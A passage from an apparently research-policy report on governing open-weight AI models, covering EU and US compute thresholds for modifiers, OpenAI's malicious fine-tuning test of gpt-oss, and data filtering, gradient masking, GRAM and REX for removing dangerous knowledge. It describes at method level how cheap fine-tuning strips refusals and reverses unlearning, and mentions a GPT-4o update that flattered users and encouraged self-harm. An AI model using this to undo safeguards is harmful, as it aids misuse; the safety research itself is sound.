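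Compute is a much worse guide to modifications. An outsider would have to train the larger example model on about 13 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of one-third of its original compute. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would use about 1/44,000 of that. The Commission reasoned, correctly, that a modification needing as much compute as the threshold probably changes the model a lot. But smaller modifications can't be assumed to be minor, because a small amount of training aimed at a model's refusals could matter more for safety than a large amount aimed at its French.

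Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that compute isn't the only legal criterion, so the European Commission could in principle decide that a modification using little compute has significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The law firm also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several modifications by the same company add up towards the threshold of one-third of the original compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed that threshold. Someone who uses little compute to remove a model's refusals could reasonably conclude that they have no duties as a provider.

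The burden then seems to fall on the original provider. One of the Commission's reasons for the one-third rule was that a provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's risks, which implies that it should foresee the effects of many smaller ones. The Commission suggests that when a customer uses a closed developer's fine-tuning service, control of the weights may help to decide who counts as having made the modification. An open-weight developer has to anticipate, before it publishes the weights, modifications that take little compute.

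### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, described dangerous abilities more directly than the EU did. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities.

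This definition suits open-weight models better than the EU's rule on modifiers does, because it also covers models that could easily be made dangerous. It would cover a model that has learned to design pathogens but refuses to help, and one that needs only slight fine-tuning to learn how. The drafters didn't define "easily", though, and a developer would have to try modifying its model to find out how easy it was. The order therefore used compute thresholds until officials could set technical conditions. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The biological threshold was lower because even a small model trained on genetic data might be dangerous in that field.

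The order required developers to report their training plans, their security measures for the weights and the results of safety tests. It didn't restrict publication, but it called for a study of models with widely available weights. The resulting NTIA report, published in July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed indicators of risk and act if the risks became large enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the government had made the reporting rules permanent.

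California's legislature went further in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models and any "derivatives" from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. Someone who modified a model would have taken over responsibility only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so.

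The bill thus explicitly made the original developer responsible for cheap modifications to its model. The developer of a closed model would have had to secure the weights and supervise any fine-tuning service. An open-weight developer would have needed good reason to believe that its model would stay safe after anyone fine-tuned it, up to that limit. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down their models, but legislators restricted this requirement to copies under the developer's control, since no one could shut down downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting.

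A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but mostly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not exempt open-weight models or ban publishing their weights. The duty to describe security for model weights covers only unreleased weights. Compute that a developer uses to fine-tune an earlier model counts towards the total. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used itself, so a person who fine-tunes someone else's model with little compute seems to have no duties.

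New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after passing it to bring it closer to California's law. The version they passed in June 2025 also covered a model made by distilling a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The EU guidelines leave such models to case-by-case designation.

The thresholds are far apart. Trained on 40 trillion tokens, the example model exceeds the EU's systemic-risk line, but it would need about 340 trillion to reach 10^26 operations. The next table compares the assumed fine-tuning run of 9 × 10^19 FLOP with the amount of compute at which an outsider takes on a developer's duties.

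| Text | Threshold for the modifier | How many times larger than the example fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | One third of the original compute, here 3.9 × 10^24 | About 44,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, and over $10 million | About 340,000 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 of the modifier's own compute, on the most natural reading | About 1.1 million |

None of these thresholds would cover someone who fine-tunes a model cheaply. The drafters had good reason to leave such people out, since a rule that covered them would also cover thousands of hospitals, students and small companies. The texts differ in what they require of the original developer, and only SB 1047 explicitly made that developer responsible for modified copies.

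### The export rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that treated open and closed models differently. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

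A developer would therefore have needed permission to send its weights to a foreign laboratory, but could have published them openly without it. Officials defended the exemption by weighing the benefits of open models against their risks, at a time when the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. American export law also generally doesn't restrict published information. Someone who modified an open model could share the new version freely by publishing it too. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026.

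The rule could have protected a closed model only for as long as its developer chose to keep it closed. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so more of them would have been released from control each time someone published a stronger open model. As the gap between open and closed models narrowed in 2026, this kind of rule would have covered fewer models.

### Licences and intended use

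Developers can set their own limits in a licence. The Llama licences come with an acceptable-use policy that forbids, among other things, work on weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure. The OpenRAIL licences, which developers used for Stable Diffusion and the BLOOM language model, forbid similar uses. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The OpenRAIL definition of a derivative includes a new model trained on the original's outputs to behave like it. On paper, licences therefore cover modified copies more fully than any of the statutes do.

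To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and persuade a court that the licence binds them. Open licences usually depend on copyright, but it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, since an algorithm rather than a human author sets their values. A developer could rely on contract law instead, but this is harder to use against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to its terms.

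No developer appears to have won a public court case over a forbidden use of an open-weight model. In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known apparent breach, saying that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it could not switch off the adapted model. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its policy had ruled out military work. Meta had more success in 2023 with takedown requests to websites hosting the leaked LLaMA files or tools for downloading them, but those requests concerned copying rather than harmful use.

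Many open-weight developers no longer forbid particular uses in their licences. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI published its 2025 open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are standard software licences that contain no list of forbidden uses. These developers gave up little control over malicious users, but use restrictions still have some effect on companies with lawyers and reputations, which may avoid a forbidden use without being sued.

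### From definition to compliance

The legal texts show that governments can define a class of models clearly enough for most developers to know whether their models belong to it. The evidence on whether developers comply is recent. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, but not those for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model to test it.

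The Commission prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The number is still striking, because the training data summary is among the easier duties to meet and applies to both open and closed models. In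 November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The EU is also testing whether a ban on a particular use can work. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services. This approach is practical because most people find such apps through a store, a search engine or an advertisement, but it doesn't reach someone who already has an open image model and runs it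 at home.

All of these enforcement efforts have targeted companies that a regulator can identify and contact. The Commission can use its requests to find out whether a developer tested its model before release, but not how many people later retrained a downloaded copy or how much effort it took to undo its safeguards.

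## Experiments on whether safety training survives modification

The European Commission can ask a developer whether it tested a model before release, but the answer is of little use if the tests measured only refusals. Developers of open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this method is flawed because a determined attacker may retrain the model before making such requests. They report that OpenAI tried to do this with its own model, gpt-oss, before publishing the weights.

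### Refusing and not knowing

A model can score zero on a question about pathogens because it doesn't know the answer or because its developer has trained it to refuse. In one test, OpenAI asked gpt-oss long-form questions about the stages of a biological attack. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored higher than the roughly 20 per cent OpenAI estimated for human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology tests to removing the refusals and letting the model search the web, which means the model already knew or could look up much of what it had seemed not to know.

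Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that what a model learns in pre-training is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It teaches the model to recognise certain requests and respond differently, without having to forget any chemistry, most of which the model still needs to help students and pharmacists. Someone who wants to reverse refusal training only has to change the response again, which is much easier than teaching a model chemistry.

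People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update, on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could therefore weaken the model's refusals, and would not know unless it tested them again.

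### How much retraining current safeguards withstand

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this kind of retraining, including unlearning methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these methods. They call the techniques for reducing risk in open-weight models immature.

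Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of 16 unsolved technical problems. They measure resistance partly in training steps, which are single adjustments of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a small batch of examples. The best fine-tuning and unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other teams' tests the best has lasted only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that designers prepare for a narrow range of attacks and outsiders try different ones. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

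The update and the review share several authors and much of the same literature, so neither independently confirms the other. But people who favour open models and people who have argued for withholding some of them were among those who wrote the review, and OpenAI's own experiment supports the same conclusion.

Safeguards that take more fine-tuning steps to remove wouldn't necessarily provide much security. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder, though they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently burdensome. Filtering the pre-training data looks more durable, but the critics' premise that anyone with the weights can remove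 a model's refusals is close to established.

### Filters that come with the weights

Some developers publish a filter alongside an open model. The model works without the filter, so removing it requires no training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling such filters trivial.

Filters are still useful to people who want them. If a school runs a tutoring service on an open model, its pupils send their questions to the school's server and can't switch off the filter there. The filter doesn't restrict the school or anyone who runs the model at home. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns companies that they may need to add safeguards to match the protection built into OpenAI's products.

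OpenAI tested whether users could persuade gpt-oss to ignore the instructions of the company running it. In one test, the larger gpt-oss model followed those instructions 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. A company can fine-tune gpt-oss to follow its instructions more reliably, but other people can also fine-tune the model to make it less reliable.

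### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025 and focused its testing on the larger model, which has 117 billion parameters. It tested whether an attacker could fine-tune this model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and further fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

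Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and with some care they preserved its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in each domain.

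They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals and got around the open models' refusals, so that they were comparing the models' abilities rather than their willingness to answer. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

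| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | About the same |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Higher than all three |
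| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, averaged | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, the only one tested |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

The retrained model was best at answering written questions about biology. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

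Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional hacking contests rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

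OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available, without significantly advancing it. They say these findings contributed to the decision to publish. Because OpenAI could do so little after publication, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology.

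OpenAI thus treated gpt-oss as acceptable to publish because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, even without its refusals. The refusals may have made the model more suitable for ordinary users, but they did not count as protection in the worst case.

### How far to trust the result

Outside review matters here because a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe to release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to report separately which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore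 examine the scores but can't check how OpenAI concluded from them that the model was below High.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model for honest purposes and then published the new weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

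Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those too. As a result, gpt-oss may have added even less than the comparison suggests.

They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each developer releases a model slightly stronger than the last open one, open models could pass High in small steps without any single release looking reckless. The models in this study are now well behind the best open ones, so its method is more useful today than its scores. The Singapore Consensus likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning.

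### When a closed model's refusals fail

Open models can refuse harmful requests about as well as closed ones. Before any retraining, the open model gpt-oss refused prohibited requests about as reliably as the closed model o4-mini, and it resisted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) about as well. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues found that attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards of major models about half the time, though the success rate had been falling. That figure comes from tests reported by developers on models released up to July 2025.

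But when refusals fail, the developer of a closed model still has account monitoring and filters outside the model, and it can withdraw a version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

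Fine-tuning services weaken this advantage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who cheaply undermined the refusals of both the open model Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The paper argues that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is a fair criticism of treating closed release as sufficient. The developer of a closed model still controls the service and the models fine-tuned through it, but Casper and colleagues regard detecting disguised harmful examples as an unsolved problem.

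Open models can also make closed ones less secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, without the closed models' developers seeing their experiments.

### Who would do it, and with what result

The people who removed safeguards in these experiments were mostly researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Retraining the very largest open models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, which Tse and colleagues think limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. However, once someone has published a modified copy, others can download it without knowing how to make one.

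Developers have published little that would help outsiders judge whether safety training survives modification. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025 and found reports of deliberate tampering tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run such tests without saying so. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not said publicly which attackers they were worried about. DeepSeek's later policy does require testing some models without guardrails.

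None of these experiments measured how often people remove a model's refusals in practice or how much harm they do afterwards. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

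## Experiments on training models without dangerous knowledge

Because refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, a developer could instead try to release a model without the dangerous knowledge. This would separate benign models from dangerous ones by capability, and the separation would hold for every copy until someone taught the model what it lacked. Since 2025, researchers have tested two ways of building such models. One is to filter the training data. The other is to confine what the model learns from texts on a dangerous subject to a part of the network that the developer can delete before release.

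### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but lacked the specialised knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and Casper also led the 2026 review that judged filtering more durable than later safeguards, so that review doesn't independently confirm their results.

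The filter had two stages. The first used a list of keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. A program searched every training document for these keywords and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This took little computing, and about 92 per cent of documents passed. In the second stage, a small language model classified the documents that had not passed by whether they were really about the dangerous subject. A history of vaccination, for example, might contain several keywords and still be harmless. This second stage used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model.

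O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. The final phase used more specialist and instructional text. The weak version filtered the main phase in the same way but used both filter stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents.

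Both versions removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the small model caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They stopped there because the unfiltered model could by then answer half the questions in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover facts that someone doing dangerous work would probably know, so researchers use it as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test is also easy to game. Guessing among the four options should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and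 colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested their own models without showing them the options.

The filtered models did no better than chance when the test left out the answer options. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice version, but still worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

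The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology, in 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given safeguards after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores. Someone who retrains a filtered model for an honest purpose is therefore less likely to make it more dangerous by accident.

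The retraining used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which may not be true. Filtering is much more durable than refusal training, but computing costs alone would deter hardly anyone.

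### Supplying the missing information

The filtered models had lost the facts but could still understand a scientific text and apply it to a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

Search tools can supply such texts to a model automatically, which makes filtering less useful for any subject that people can easily look up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same text without the model, so the model might add little. This reply is convincing when the answer is in one readable paragraph, but less so when someone needs to find and combine results from dozens of technical papers, because a capable model may do that much better than a novice.

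O'Brien and colleagues prevented the models from using the abstracts by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. But they applied circuit breaking after the main training, and none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

The same weakness could be useful under closed release. A developer could give everyone the filtered model but connect it to a library of virology papers only for users it trusts. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to any library they like.

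### Confining knowledge to part of the network

Filtering works only if the developer finds the dangerous documents. Shilov and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when the developer missed some. In their method, selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Gradients are the changes that the training algorithm proposes to the model's weights, and the developer blocks some of them depending on the text the model is training on. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

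*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended this idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the main network, called the core. The table shows what each method does with different kinds of text.

| Training text | Selective gradient masking | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
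| Labelled as a dangerous subject | The whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part learns | The core and that subject's module make the prediction; the module always learns and the core learns some of the time |
| Labelled as general | The reserved part is off, and only the rest learns | The core learns; sometimes a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too |
| Unlabelled | The whole network predicts and learns | The core and all the modules predict and learn |

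Both methods train the main network to work on general text without the removable part. Otherwise, deleting that part could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

These methods differ from filtering in how they handle unlabelled text. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it like any other text. With gradient masking, the reserved part of the model has already begun to specialise in virology by the time the model trains on the unlabelled paper, so most of the learning happens there. Shilov and colleagues observed this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. When they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, filtering quickly stopped working, while gradient masking got worse more slowly. However, the model trained with gradient masking learned English less well than one trained on filtered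 data.

They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the gradient-masked model knew less biology than either filtered model, but it needed about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. When the team retrained the models on biology, the gradient-masked and strictly filtered models each took 92 million tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for an unlearning method.

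### How GRAM produces several models from one

A developer who wants one model with virology and another without it could train two models on different data. With many subjects, this becomes far too expensive. GRAM trains once and lets the developer switch modules on or off afterwards. In each layer, the calculation is

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, and each other E is the module for one subject. Each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if the developer removes it. With four modules, there are 16 possible combinations.

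Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on this. They measured the results with what they call the compute ratio. It compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. For a model M and a set of texts D,

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

Here B is the finished baseline, and ℓ is a model's error when it predicts the next token in the texts. L(s) is the baseline's error on those texts after s steps of training, and L⁻¹ gives the step at which the baseline had a particular error. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and the new model's error on virology equals the baseline's error at step 6,100, the new model's ratio for virology is 0.61. A ratio of 1 means the new model matches the finished baseline.

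Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million computer-generated children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules and treated the rest as general text. On topics whose modules they kept, GRAM had an average ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. In one version, they kept stories about alien encounters but removed stories about deadlines. The ratio for deadline stories was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

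These figures show that removal was only partial, partly because of what the ratio measures. The filtered model had never read a story labelled as being about a deadline and still scored 0.65. It had learned grammar, vocabulary and how stories usually go from other children's stories, and that was most of what it needed. No method could have brought the ratio near zero without making the model bad at stories in general. So the figures are good evidence that GRAM imitates filtering, but they don't measure how much a person could still learn from the model about the removed subject.

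The developer can also choose how strictly to separate the subjects by changing how often the core learns from a module's texts. When Roland and colleagues never let the core learn from them, the ratio was 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When they always let it, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. The model improved on the retained topics but also on those they were trying to remove, because stories on different topics have a lot in common.

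### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

Next they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both at keeping knowledge of a subject and at removing it. The models' general abilities stayed close to the baseline. GRAM needed one training run, compared with five for filtering.

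Roland and colleagues got almost as good results with a simpler method, in which they trained a model on filtered data and then trained a small removable add-on for each subject. GRAM was better when they switched on several subjects together, and much better when half the training data had no labels. In the test with missing labels, which used a smaller model, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. This is probably GRAM's most useful advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the team removed the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in other languages, and GRAM might work less well in that case.

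Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those with subjects removed fell further behind the baseline on those subjects but stayed close to it on general text. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more of the details of each subject. GRAM matched filtering at every size, but the two largest sizes had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure distorted GRAM's score on the retained subject at 5 billion parameters.

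This result is encouraging for filtering, but it doesn't mean that large filtered models are safer than small ones. In their summary, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. As models grow, a filtered model could fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still become good enough at virology to be dangerous. A capability threshold has to be based on how much the model can do, which the compute ratio doesn't measure.

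To test whether removed abilities would come back, the team retrained each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM and filtering resisted this retraining about equally well, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. Larger models recovered less than smaller ones, probably at least partly because the team used the same 0.5 million tokens for every size. That was about a fifth of the original training text on each subject for the smallest model, but only about 1/500 for the largest. O'Brien and colleagues had retrained their models on about 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues describe their own test as modelling a limited adversary, and expect that more data would partly restore the removed abilities.

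### Removing knowledge from finished models

Filtering and GRAM both require a developer to train a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from models that already had it. Their method, REX, works on "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

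Jin and colleagues first identified the experts that a model used more for dangerous text than for general text, and added copies of them to each layer. They then continued training on both kinds of text. Dangerous text updated only the new experts, while general text updated only the original ones. The router learned to send dangerous text to the new experts. Finally, the team deleted the new experts and applied an unlearning method to the remaining model.

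They tested this on three recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, which are several times larger and much more capable than the models in the other experiments. The table gives the scores for Qwen3.5 on WMDP-Bio and on the equivalent test for cybersecurity. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on both.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 57.6% |
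| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 43.2% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| The same stripped model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 35.9% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 27.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row. They show that a developer can fine-tune the full model to make it a better assistant, then delete the experts and still have a public model with little dangerous knowledge. With the best unlearning method they compared this with, the biology score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

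The fourth row matters more for open release, because people who download the public model get the stripped version, without the experts that would absorb new dangerous knowledge. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a stripped model on 250 million tokens, its biology score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 per cent. The training data was an ordinary mixture with the life sciences taken out, so someone who chose data to restore the knowledge would probably raise the score further. The second row also shows that deleting the experts leaves much of the knowledge in the rest of the model, so REX depends heavily on unlearning, which is easier to reverse.

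REX also removed some useful biology knowledge. On a broad test of academic subjects, the stripped Intern-S2 scored 68 per cent in biology and health, compared with 86 per cent for a version treated with unlearning alone. The two scored about the same in other subjects.

A developer who uses REX or GRAM also has to protect the parts it removes. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the stripped Qwen3.5, its biology score returned to 80.8 per cent without further training. If the removed parts leaked after the developer published the stripped model, anyone could combine the two. A closed developer's removed parts could also be stolen, but the thief would need the rest of the model too.

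### How long removal lasts

Two studies from late 2026 are less encouraging about filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom also work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein models, which are trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins rather than on text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. They aren't general-purpose models, but developers often publish their weights, and a model that makes accurate predictions about viruses could help someone design a dangerous virus.

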